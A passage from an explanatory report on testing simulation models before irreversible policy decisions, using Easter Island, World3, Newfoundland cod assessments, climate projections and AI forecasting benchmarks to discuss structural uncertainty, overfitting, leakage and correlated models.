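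| Genocide | Steady at about 4,000 until 1722, then falls to below 800 | Introduced diseases | Carry on as before, but keep foreign ships away |
| Slow decline | Peaks at about 6,700 in the 1300s, falls to about 3,000 by 1722 and then to 1,500 | Loss of the forest, then disease | Clear less forest, expand farming and keep foreign ships away |

The evidence favoured the slow decline, because radiocarbon dates from charcoal suggest that forest clearance peaked early and then tapered off. But Brandt and Merico could not rule out any of the three histories, because the three sets of results overlapped when they varied the parameters widely.

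The three simulations differ only in their parameters, but those parameters determine which cause does the damage. The model could represent the genocide account only because its builders had included equations for disease. Brander and Taylor's 1998 model has no such equations, so no choice of numbers could make it produce a collapse caused by disease. Calibrating it more carefully would never have revealed this structural uncertainty.

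### What later evidence could and could not settle

Archaeologists also use radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to population, assuming that more people leave more remains to date. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, used such dates to compare several models formally. Approximate Bayesian computation means running a model many times with different parameters and keeping the runs whose output resembles the data. DiNapoli and colleagues found a resilient population rather than a collapse.

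However, *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, published a year earlier, argued for a collapse from 244 radiocarbon dates. The archaeologist Mulrooney had compiled 218 of those same dates and had seen no convincing evidence of a sudden collapse in them.

*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) provided a more independent test, using the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains date from between 1670 and 1950. A severe population crash reduces genetic variety in later generations because everyone descends from a few survivors. The researchers compared the genomes with simulations of different population histories and rejected the severe crash in the 1600s that the ecocide account requires.

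This is strong evidence against one of the three histories, but it has limits. Fifteen people is a small sample, although each genome carries traces of many ancestors. The method estimates effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic variety, not a headcount. Rejecting a severe crash does not rule out a mild or gradual decline, so the slow decline is still possible. The genomes also cannot show why the forest disappeared.

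Merico points out that nobody seriously disputes the deforestation itself. The population losses after European contact are also well documented. Brander and Taylor report that Peruvian slave traders took about a third of the islanders in 1862 and 1863, smallpox then killed most of the rest, and only 111 people remained in 1877.

The argument is mainly about how many people lived on the island before 1722. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, also from 2024, notes that estimates have ranged from about 3,000 to more than 17,000. With a range that wide, almost any population curve can look like a good fit. The paper also found that earlier researchers had overestimated the area of the island's rock gardens, where farmers used stones to protect their crops.

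### World3: scenarios that have not yet diverged

World3 is the computer model behind the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an informal group interested in global problems. The model simulates the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, growth continues until resources run short, and then industry, food production and population collapse.

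*The Limits to Growth* said that its scenarios were not predictions, but people used this kind of model to advise governments. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) reports that Jay Forrester, who founded the modelling method, advised a committee of the US Congress to curtail investment in industry and food production in order to slow population growth. If Congress had followed that advice and it had been mistaken, no later correction could have made up for the resulting hunger.

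World3 contains about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, according to a line-by-line translation of the model into a modern programming language. Only 33 of the equations track stocks and flows, where strict bookkeeping applies. For example, the population can change only through births and deaths. The other equations can take almost any form. World3 multiplies the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy, so if health services disappeared, life expectancy would fall to the model's minimum of 20 years. If the modelers had added the effects instead, the loss would have removed only one of four contributions. Few people who saw the famous graphs would have known that the modelers had chosen to multiply the effects.

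*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model. The table shows how often each scenario was the closest fit. The counts add up to more than ten because Herrington counted every scenario in a tie. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count.

| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens | Times closest to the data |
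|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse through pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptional technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus a change in social priorities | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

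This is not good evidence for the technology scenario, because data can separate two scenarios only if the gap between them is larger than the error in the data. For human welfare, the four scenarios differed from the latest observation by 1% to 4%, while Herrington allowed for errors of up to 20%. The two best-fitting scenarios barely diverge before 2020, although one ends in collapse and the other in a fairly soft landing. Herrington acknowledges this and adds that one more year of data could change which scenario fits best.

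The four scenarios therefore described largely the same past, so comparing them with the data in 2019 could do little to distinguish them. The parts that matter for policy were still in the future. An adviser who learns that an AI-built simulation matches fifty years of data should ask when its predictions under the different policies begin to diverge. If they diverge only after the data end, the match provides almost no evidence about which policy is better.

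### Why recalibrating a model does not test its structure

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used a computer to search for better parameters. They selected 35 parameters and eight data series, including population, food and carbon dioxide. The program tried about 60 values for each parameter in turn, kept the one with the lowest error, and repeated this until the error stopped falling. The overall error fell from 0.3318 in the business-as-usual scenario to 0.2719, a drop of 18%. The recalibrated model still showed a collapse caused by a resource shortage, starting between 2024 and 2030.

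The results for individual variables and parameters are less reassuring than the total. The fit improved greatly for industrial output and pollution but became worse for food, resources and human welfare, with the error for welfare doubling. The program also raised the share of the working-age population in the labour force from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible if taken literally, and lengthened the delay before pollution has its effect from 20 years to more than 110. Values like these may mean that the parameters are compensating for something wrong or missing in the equations.

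The search also gave different answers from different starting points. When Nebel and colleagues began with the standard estimate of the world's resources, the program settled slightly below it. When they began with double that amount, it settled between the two values, with a slightly lower overall error. The data therefore did not determine the quantity that triggers the collapse. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015), an earlier recalibration, had already named non-renewable resources among the assumptions that available data could not easily check.

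A search of this kind can change a model's parameters but not its equations. An 18% improvement shows that the old parameters were not the best ones for World3, but not that World3 is better than a model with a different structure, because the search tested no other structure. The economist Robert Solow, for instance, objected in 1973 that scarcity would raise prices and encourage people to find substitutes. To test that objection, researchers would fit a model with prices to the same eight data series, with a similar number of adjustable parameters, and see whether it matched the data as well without projecting a collapse.

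In January 2026, Warm (2026) noted in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* that the recalibrated model showed a severe industrial slump by 2025, which had not happened. He blamed data distorted by the pandemic. He also noted that the model left out renewable energy and the ageing of buildings and bridges, but he did not change its equations. Instead, he raised the estimate of initial resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, which made industrial output fit car production better and moved the peak to about the present. He found that three different resource values were all compatible with the car data, and that production figures for 2026 to 2028 would be needed to distinguish between them. Each such adjustment may be reasonable, but if every missed date is met with another one, the predictions do not test the model.

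World3's defenders reply that the model is about patterns of behaviour, and that no single date or parameter matters much. Herrington cites work by Graham Turner, who repeated the parameter changes that critics had used to show that the model was oversensitive, and found that overshoot and collapse still occurred. Defenders answer the charge that World3 underrates human ingenuity by pointing to the technology scenario, where very rapid innovation still does not prevent a decline. Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, describes models as qualitative illustrations of possible futures, but says that people can start to treat them differently as the dates come closer.

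Material growth on a finite planet has to stop eventually, and a model can help people think about what might stop it. But a pattern that survives changes to the parameters may come from the equations, so it is not independent evidence that the equations are right. Models with other structures have given milder results. Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, used a different model for a 2012 forecast and got stagnation followed by decline, without a collapse. Nebel and colleagues describe Earth4All, a newer model with separate regions and a measure of social tension, whose authors no longer focus on sharp declines. World3 may be a good reason to worry about limits, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible policy that makes sense only if collapse is coming by a particular route.

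### Building rivals and finding the observation that separates them

Both cases suggest that, before releasing the insect, the ministry should commission several models that assume different causes and use different equations, not just different parameters. At least one team should try to build the most credible model in which the release goes wrong. If a capable team cannot do this without contradicting the evidence, that is a better argument for the release than another good fit from the original model.

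The teams then fit their models to the same data. The ministry should keep every model that matches the data within measurement error, unless the fit requires impossible values, such as a labour force larger than the population. The models should also have similar numbers of adjustable parameters, so that none fits better just by overfitting.

Analysts next run each surviving model with and without the release. The results may differ in many ways that do not affect the decision, such as whether the weed retreats in four years or seven. Analysts look for differences that would reverse the recommendation. If no credible rival model reverses it, structural uncertainty matters much less for this decision.

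Suppose that two models survive. In the first, the insect eats only the weed and starves when the weed runs out. In the second, it prefers the weed but turns to native plants when the weed becomes scarce, so that native plants make up a share of its diet equal to

N / (N + 50W)

where N is the amount of native plants within reach and W is the amount of weed. When there is ten times as much weed as native plants, this share is about 0.2%, too little for anyone to notice in a feeding test. When the insect has done its job and there is only a hundredth as much weed as native plants, the share is about 67%. Both models fit every record from places with plenty of weed. They give opposite advice because the release would create conditions that none of the records cover.

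The last step is to find an observation that the two models predict differently. More weed maps will not help, because both models expect the same maps. A better test is to put the insects in cages with native plants and very little weed. Suppose they would leave the native plants alone with a probability of 0.95 if the first model is right, but only 0.10 if the second is. If the ministry considered the two models equally likely beforehand and the insects leave the native plants alone, the probability of the first model rises to

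0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.90

If only these two models are possible, and the first guarantees success while the second guarantees failure, this is also the value of p. It has risen from well below the 0.80 threshold for release without a trial to above it. It is still below 0.975, the threshold when a perfect island trial is available at a cost of 10, so the ministry should run the island trial as well. Even so, the cage test provided more information, at little cost, than years of refitting the original model could have.

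Sometimes nobody can make the observation that would separate the models before a decision is due. Ancient DNA evidence against one of the Easter Island histories came only in 2024, and World3's scenarios could be separated only by waiting for them to diverge. The ministry then has to choose an action while the models still disagree, which usually favours a smaller or more reversible one.

### Why many agreeing models may count as one

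Until recently, models were so expensive to build that a ministry might have been able to afford only two or three rivals. An AI system can now write twenty in a short time. When all twenty recommend the release, their agreement is weaker support than it appears if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of twenty models has a 30% chance of overlooking a danger. If the models are independent, the chance that all twenty overlook it is 0.3 to the twentieth power, or about 1 in 29 billion. If they would all inherit the omission from a shared source, the chance is still 30%.

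Most cases fall between these extremes, and a standard formula from statistics covers them. Let each of n models estimate the same quantity, such as the loss of native plants, with errors of variance v. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The error of their average then has a variance of

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent models would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

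m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of models | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, twenty models are worth little more than one, and a thousand are hardly better than twenty. Each model's error has a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own, and averaging more models gradually removes only the second part. The effective number of independent models therefore can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about twice as much as the twenty.

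Estimating r is the hard part. The ministry cannot infer it from how closely the models agree, since models that are all correct also agree. It has to compare the models' errors on past cases where the answer is known, and the correlation in those cases may differ from the correlation for a new kind of policy. The formula also assumes that all the models are about equally accurate. It is more useful for showing how quickly the value of extra models disappears than for giving a precise count.

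Models that AI systems build are likely to be highly correlated, because twenty runs of one system draw on the same training, and systems from different companies have probably learned from much of the same literature. Human modellers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Most of the 30 or so articles on Easter Island used one predator–prey structure and similar dates for settlement, so their agreement about a collapse was much weaker evidence than their number suggests. According to *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, the collapse story remains prominent in ecology and mathematics even though many researchers who work on the island have moved away from it. An AI system asked to model Easter Island might well start from the same story.

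Varying where the models come from is safer than asking the AI system for more variety, though asking may help a little. The ministry could give one team only the laboratory records and another only field reports from countries where the insect already lives. It could ask an entomologist and a botanist to separately list the important causes before either sees a model. It should also ask for a list of the causes each model includes, to see whether all twenty leave out the same one.

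## Checking for overfitting and for predictions made in advance

Several independent models may match every record of the river basin, agree that the release is safe, and still be wrong about what happens next. The modellers could see those records while they worked, so the ministry would learn more from predictions written down before anyone knew the outcome.

### How a model can fit the past too well

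Suppose surveyors find that the weed covers 10%, 13%, 14%, 18% and 19% of the basin in five successive years. A straight line through these figures misses each of them by less than one percentage point and predicts about 22% for the sixth year. A curve with five adjustable parameters passes through all five figures exactly, but predicts 0% for the sixth year. The curve fits better because it bends to follow every small error in the surveys, which also makes its forecast absurd. This fault, called overfitting, is much harder to see in a simulation with hundreds of parameters.

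The usual check is to fit the model to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest, called the held-out data. In the example, the true figure for the fifth year was 19%. A line fitted to the first four surveys predicts 20%, and a curve that passes exactly through all four predicts 30%.

Testing a model on held-out data works only while those data stay hidden. An AI system can build a thousand versions of a model, score each one on the held-out data and keep the best. If the data consist of ten yes-or-no outcomes, a version that guesses at random has about a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right, so about eleven of a thousand such versions would do so. The ministry should ask how many versions were scored, and should keep a final batch of data that neither the modellers nor the AI system can access until they have chosen a version.

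How modellers choose which data to hide also matters. Many choose at random, which is misleading when neighbouring places or successive years resemble each other. If two plots are a hundred metres apart and only one is hidden, a model can score well by repeating the other's value. Pierre Ploton and colleagues measured this effect in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). They trained a model to map the mass of trees in central African forests, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. When they hid plots at random, the model seemed to explain more than half of the variation. When they hid plots far from the training plots, it explained almost none.

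Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that testing on distant places can be too harsh. If surveyors have sampled a whole region properly and the map only has to fill the gaps, most places on it are close to a sampled one. That seems right for maps, but the ministry has no records from a basin that contains the insect, so it is predicting beyond its data rather than filling gaps. Its hidden cases should differ from the training cases about as much as the release differs from anything in the records. It could hide whole river basins or, better, whole countries where the insect already lives.

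### Leakage and hindsight

Putting neighbouring plots in both the training and test data is one form of leakage. In their 2023 article *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 research fields. They also re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Some had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained traces of the answers.

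Leakage is harder to rule out with language models, because a model may already have read how a past event ended. The 2026 paper *Simulated ignorance fails* argues that telling the model to disregard what it has read does not reliably solve the problem.

In their 2025 paper *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues describe less obvious leaks. A search engine restricted to pages from before a certain date may still return pages edited after it. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a tester in 2026 collects only questions that already have answers, a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can be included only if it has already happened.

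Hindsight can bias a simulation even if no language model runs inside it. An AI system asked to write an epidemic model using only data from January 2020 would probably include infection by people without symptoms, because its training data showed that this mattered. The epidemic model might then "forecast" the following spring very well but be useless for predicting the next unknown disease. The safest test compares predictions, stored where nobody can change them, with events that happen after the AI system's training has ended.

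### Northern cod in the 1980s

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador has a long record of predictions that people acted on before they knew the outcome. In 1977, after foreign fleets had badly depleted the cod, Canada took control of most of the waters where they live and aimed to let boats take about 20% of the fishable stock each year.

Government scientists could not count the cod, so they estimated their number from past catches and two indicators: how much fish commercial trawlers caught for a given effort, and a yearly survey by research vessels. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describes what went wrong. The survey always suggested a smaller stock than the trawlers' catch rates did. The scientists had no good reason to give either indicator more weight, and they usually chose a figure about midway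 between the two. Their three criteria for the best fit nearly always gave different answers, and they did not apply them consistently from year to year.

The survey count jumped in 1986, which brought the two indicators closer together. The stock could not have grown that much since 1985, but the scientists had some reason to distrust the low counts of 1984 and 1985, because the water had been unusually cold and the counts of some lightly fished flatfish also fell. That made the high count easier to accept. The 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, and the catch limit for 1988 was 266,000 tonnes.

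Two more years of data showed that the 1986 count had been a fluke. The trawlers' catch rate had more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. By 1990, the scientists put the 1986 stock at only about 60% of their 1987 estimate. Their revised figures implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which was supposed to keep the stock roughly stable for a year.

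*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) found that boats had been killing cod at at least double the intended rate since 1977. The review criticised the scientists for being overconfident in their predictions, and suggested that they might have noticed the problem sooner if they had taken inshore fishermen's growing doubts as a warning. Yet it too found no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The government closed the fishery in July 1992. About 30,000 people lost their work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. People expected the cod to return within a few years, but the closure lasted 32 years.

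The estimates were not the only cause of the collapse. *An assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 1999) explains that the authorities suspended their fixed target rate of fishing to cut quotas gradually and spare the industry. It cites simulations in which this decision turned a severe decline into a collapse, although this counterfactual claim comes from another model.

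Researchers still disagree about why the cod disappeared. In *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, Winters and Brattey (1998) compared three explanations: overfishing that the assessments had missed, a sudden rise in natural deaths, and a move to inshore waters. They rejected the first because catches in inshore traps had held up until 1991. The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?* reports that in 2019 two other scientists ran a different model on the government's data and found that overfishing had played a much larger part than the government's model suggested. The forecasts failed, but nobody can say for certain which assumption was wrong.

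Some researchers later found statistical warning signs in the data from before the collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a reanalysis by Boettiger and Hastings, who could not distinguish these signs from random noise. The first researchers had also chosen this stock because it was known to have collapsed. An AI system that searches old records for signs of a disaster will usually find some, so it should also have to show that the same signs were absent where no disaster followed.

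### Northern cod since the fishery reopened

In 2023, the government's scientists extended their model back to 1954 and lowered the limit below which they class the stock as critical. The old limit was roughly 40% higher, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024). Estimates of the stock since 1983 barely changed, but the stock had been above the new limit since 2016. Commercial fishing resumed in 2024.

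The scientists then revised the model again. Fishermen were returning fewer tags from marked cod than expected, which conflicted with the survey and catch data. In 2026, the scientists left out all tag data since 2020 as an interim measure, although they did not know why the returns had fallen. The table compares Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) with its *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The figures are thousands of tonnes of spawning cod, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

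| Year | Estimate made in 2025 | Estimate made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 541 (433–677) | 284 (198–410) |
| 2023 | 496 (380–648) | 291 (217–389) |
| 2024 | 444 (356–553) | 338 (268–426) |
| 2025 | 524 (404–678) | 449 (363–554) |
| 2026 | – | 542 (423–696) |

The estimate for 2022 fell by nearly half within a year, and the two intervals for that year do not overlap. Each interval allowed for uncertainty within one version of the model, but not for the possibility that the scientists would change versions. The trend also changed, from a stock that was hardly growing in the 2025 figures to one that had nearly doubled in four years in the 2026 figures.

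The 2025 assessment gave a 70% chance that the stock would shrink by 2026 if catches were about as large as the government later authorised. The 2026 assessment shows growth of about 21%. One such miss is weak evidence, because a forecaster who gives 70% should be wrong three times in ten. The scientists had also expected capelin, the small fish that cod eat, to decline, but capelin stayed near their highest level since their own collapse in 1991.

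In June 2026, the government raised the northern cod catch limit from 38,000 tonnes to just under 60,000, as VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reported. The assessment gave a 70% probability that the stock was in the "healthy zone". The conservation group Oceana Canada objected in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that this label resulted more from changed benchmarks than from an increase in fish. The government's scientists partly agree, writing that the stock's status has tended to improve by more than changes in its biomass would justify. Another group, Oceans North (2026), had asked the government to hold the total catch at 42,867 tonnes.

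There is also a reasonable case for the increase. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) quotes a fisheries scientist who estimates that boats take 5% to 7% of the stock each year, well below the usual sustainable rate of about 20%. The assessment gave only a 5% chance that the stock would be critical by 2029 with catches of about 64,000 tonnes a year. That probability comes from the model that had just halved its estimate for 2022, so it deserves some caution. But the government can cut the quota again the following year, while a ministry cannot take back an insect it has released.

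### Fish stocks worldwide

Lilly and colleagues describe a "retrospective" problem, in which new data repeatedly lower old estimates. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, looked for this problem in 230 fish stocks. They compared the estimates scientists made at the time with the latest assessment's estimates for the same year.

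For 66% of the stocks, the earlier estimates were too high on average. The mean overestimate was 11.5%, but 17% of the estimates were more than 1.5 times the later figure and 8.5% were more than double. The bias was worst for overfished stocks, where a mistake matters most. Their assessments often showed a rise in the last two years that vanished when scientists added more data, which Edgar and colleagues call a "phantom recovery". After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 24 of the stocks had collapsed, not 13. Scientists tended to underestimate stocks in good condition.

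Nobody knows the true size of these stocks, so the latest assessment is only a better-informed estimate. Sorting stocks by that estimate may also exaggerate the pattern. If the latest figure for a stock is too low by chance, the stock is more likely to count as overfished, and its older estimates will look too high. Experts have not agreed on how common the bias is, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025).

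*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024) advises managers in doubt to use the lower end of the confidence range. This is sensible, but it would not have been enough for northern cod, where the lower end of the 2025 estimate for 2022 was 433,000 tonnes and the estimate a year later was 284,000.

The ministry can run the same kind of check on its own simulation with little extra work. Modellers remove the last year of data, refit the model and record its estimates, then repeat this with the last two years removed, then three, and so on. If the estimates keep moving in one direction as the data are added back, the current estimate is probably biased in the same direction as the earlier ones.

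### Why climate projections did better

Climate scientists have a much better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, made between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it.

Each projection combined a model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases with an assumption about future levels of those gases. To test the model separately, Hausfather and colleagues in effect compared the ratio

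R = ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing, the extra energy that the gases and other influences add to the climate system. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. A famous projection from 1988 by James Hansen and colleagues, for instance, showed too much warming, largely because it assumed too much methane and other gases.

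This correction is fair as a test of the model, because scientists measure the gases independently. The corrected test is enough for a minister who wants to know what a given cut in emissions would do, because that answer depends on R being right. Deciding how high to build a sea wall also requires a good forecast of emissions, which the corrected test does not check.

These projections probably did better than the cod assessments for several reasons. The conservation of energy limits how the planet can respond to extra heat, while no comparable law fixes how many young cod survive. Thermometers measure temperature directly, but nobody observes the whole cod stock. A global average also smooths out local errors. The earliest modellers could not have overfitted their models to the warming of recent decades, because most of it had not happened yet.

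Even so, these 17 results are not independent, because the models share much of their physics and scientists tested them all on one planet over overlapping decades. Success with global temperature also does not show that a model can predict rainfall in a particular valley or the effects of something nobody has tried, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for decades.

### How well AI systems forecast

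Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 scores from ForecastBench, a test in which people and AI systems forecast future events and lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. In October 2025, ForecastBench's organisers reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. They had changed the scoring to adjust for question difficulty, so the two sets are not directly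 comparable.

Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, avoided leakage by having four leading models forecast all 104 matches, which were played after the models' training had ended. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, though stronger models released since then may do better. The four tested models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so their agreement was little more informative than a single forecast.

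AI systems have done better in weather forecasting. In December 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model beat the leading conventional system for forecasts of up to 15 days on 97% of 1,320 measures. Its developers correctly split the data by time, training the model on weather up to 2018 and testing it on weather from 2019. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025.

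The most relevant result for AI-built simulations comes from epidemic forecasting. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, published by Google researchers in September 2025, describes a system that writes and improves scientific software. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the models were tested retrospectively, whereas the human teams behind the combined forecast had submitted their predictions before the outcomes were known. A full season of forecasts submitted in advance would be stronger evidence.

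### Whether this skill carries over to an untried policy

Some skill at short-range forecasting probably carries over to long-range questions. A forecaster with a good record has shown that it can weigh evidence and avoid overconfidence, which is useful for almost any question. The ministry has little reason to trust long-range forecasts from a system that does badly on short-range questions.

A good average score can hide failures on rare questions. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions, ten of which are about untried policies. On the other 990, its average Brier score is 0.100. If it gives each of the ten policies a 90% chance of success and all ten fail, its overall score rises only to 0.107. The ministry should ask for the scores on questions like its own, even if there are only a few.

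Yongqiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version of an AI weather model on all the data and another on data without any of the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. However, a version trained on strong storms from other oceans had some skill at forecasting them in an ocean whose strong storms were left out of its training data. This suggests that records of the insect in other countries may be more useful to the ministry than many extra years of records from its own basin.

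Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. In a 2022 paper evaluating forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, Estee Cramer and colleagues found that errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. The decline varies by subject. The timing of an eclipse is easy to predict centuries ahead, but the insect's effects would depend on breeding, weather and other species over decades, which makes them more like an epidemic.

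The most serious difficulty is that a good forecast may not require knowledge of causes. An AI system could predict next year's weed cover very accurately by extending this year's map, without information about what the insect eats. Its record on those forecasts would be almost irrelevant to the counterfactual claim that releasing the insect is safe.

### How many tests a threshold demands

If a model has a record of relevant predictions, the ministry can work out how much that record proves. Let q be the highest error rate that it will accept. If the true error rate were q, the chance of getting n independent predictions right in a row would be

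(1 − q)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, the ministry needs this chance to be no more than 5%. The number of tests without a failure must therefore be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

The threshold for releasing the insect without a trial was 0.80, which allows an error rate of 20%. The formula gives 13.4, so the ministry needs 14 tests. With a perfect island trial available at a cost of 10, the threshold for immediate release was 0.975, which allows an error rate of 2.5% and requires 119 tests. The last column shows how many tests are needed if the model fails one of them.

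| Threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 0.975 | 2.5% | 119 | 188 |

The 95% here is again a convention, and a ministry could justify a less demanding rule. The thresholds apply to p, the probability that this one release goes well, and p can be high enough before anyone is 95% confident about the error rate. If the ministry starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, its estimate of p after n successes and no failures is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That reaches 0.80 after 3 tests and 0.975 after 38. But this starting assumption is hard to defend for a new kind of model, and the estimate depends heavily on it when there are few tests. The 95% rule is a better standard when nobody can justify a starting assumption.

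The tests also have to be independent and comparable. Predictions for ten stretches of one river in the same wet summer may all succeed for the same reason. If the results of any two tests have a correlation of 0.05, a rough estimate from the formula for the effective number of models is that 119 tests are worth only about 17 independent ones. In a comparable test, the model would predict the effects of releasing a plant-eating insect into a new ecosystem, and someone would later check the native plants. Forecasts of next month's weed cover would not be comparable, however many there were.

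### What to use when there are too few tests

Irreversible actions seldom provide 14 comparable tests, let alone 119, because governments take few of them and each differs from the last. The results may take decades to appear. Where old cases exist, an AI system's training data probably includes their outcomes.

The record of similar actions can supply part of what is missing. *What magnitude are observed non-target impacts from weed biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) reviewed the fairly long record of biological control of weeds. Of 512 species released against weeds, more than 99% had no known significant harmful effects on other plants. That would put the chance of avoiding such harm above even the 0.975 threshold, though some harms may be unknown because nobody looked for them. Scientists had also tested many of these species on native plants before release, so the figure applies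 to the ministry's insect only if the insect has passed similar tests and nobody has a specific reason to worry, such as the rival model in which it turns to native plants when the weed runs out. The figure also doesn't measure whether the insect would control the weed.

This record is evidence about releasing insects in general. To test the simulation itself, the ministry could collect past releases with little published about them, give the modellers only what people knew before each release, and have them predict what happened. Someone outside the modelling team should choose the cases and include some that went badly. The modellers could use an AI system whose training ended before the results came out, if one is available. Even five or six cases could expose a bad model, although they could not prove a model was good enough.

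The ministry can also test each link in the causal chain separately. A simulation that predicts safety must include predictions about how many eggs the insect lays, how far it flies, how many survive the winter and what it eats when hungry. Modellers can write down a range for each before anyone runs the experiment. If the insect flies three times as far as predicted, the ministry learns of a serious error in the simulation without having released the insect. Correct predictions for every link are weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the overall outcome, because the links may interact in the wild in ways that no cage can reproduce.

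For every test, the modellers should record the prediction, its range, the result that would count as a failure and the version of the model they used, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. The cod scientists had sensible reasons for most of their revisions, but when a model changes every year, no single version builds up a track record.

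## Checking whether simulated people behave like real ones

The ministry needs to predict what farmers in the basin will do, as well as what the insect will eat. When the weed dies back, it will leave bare river banks, and native plants will return only if farmers keep their cattle off the banks. Otherwise another invasive weed will probably spread there. The ministry plans to pay farmers to fence the banks. It has never run such a scheme, so it asks an AI system to simulate the basin's 10,000 farmers and estimate how many would join.

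### How a generative agent simulation works

Each simulated farmer starts as a persona, a short description such as "58, keeps 200 cattle, distrusts the ministry". Researchers write personas by hand, generate them with AI or derive them from data about real people, according to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). Agents often also have a planning module and a memory that stores text about past events and retrieves what seems relevant.

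At each step, the program combines the persona, some memories and the current situation into a prompt. The prompt might include the news that the ministry's letter has arrived and two neighbours have already put up fences, followed by the question of what the farmer does. The language model replies with a decision and perhaps a message to a neighbour, which the program adds to both agents' memories. The model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different decision in another run.

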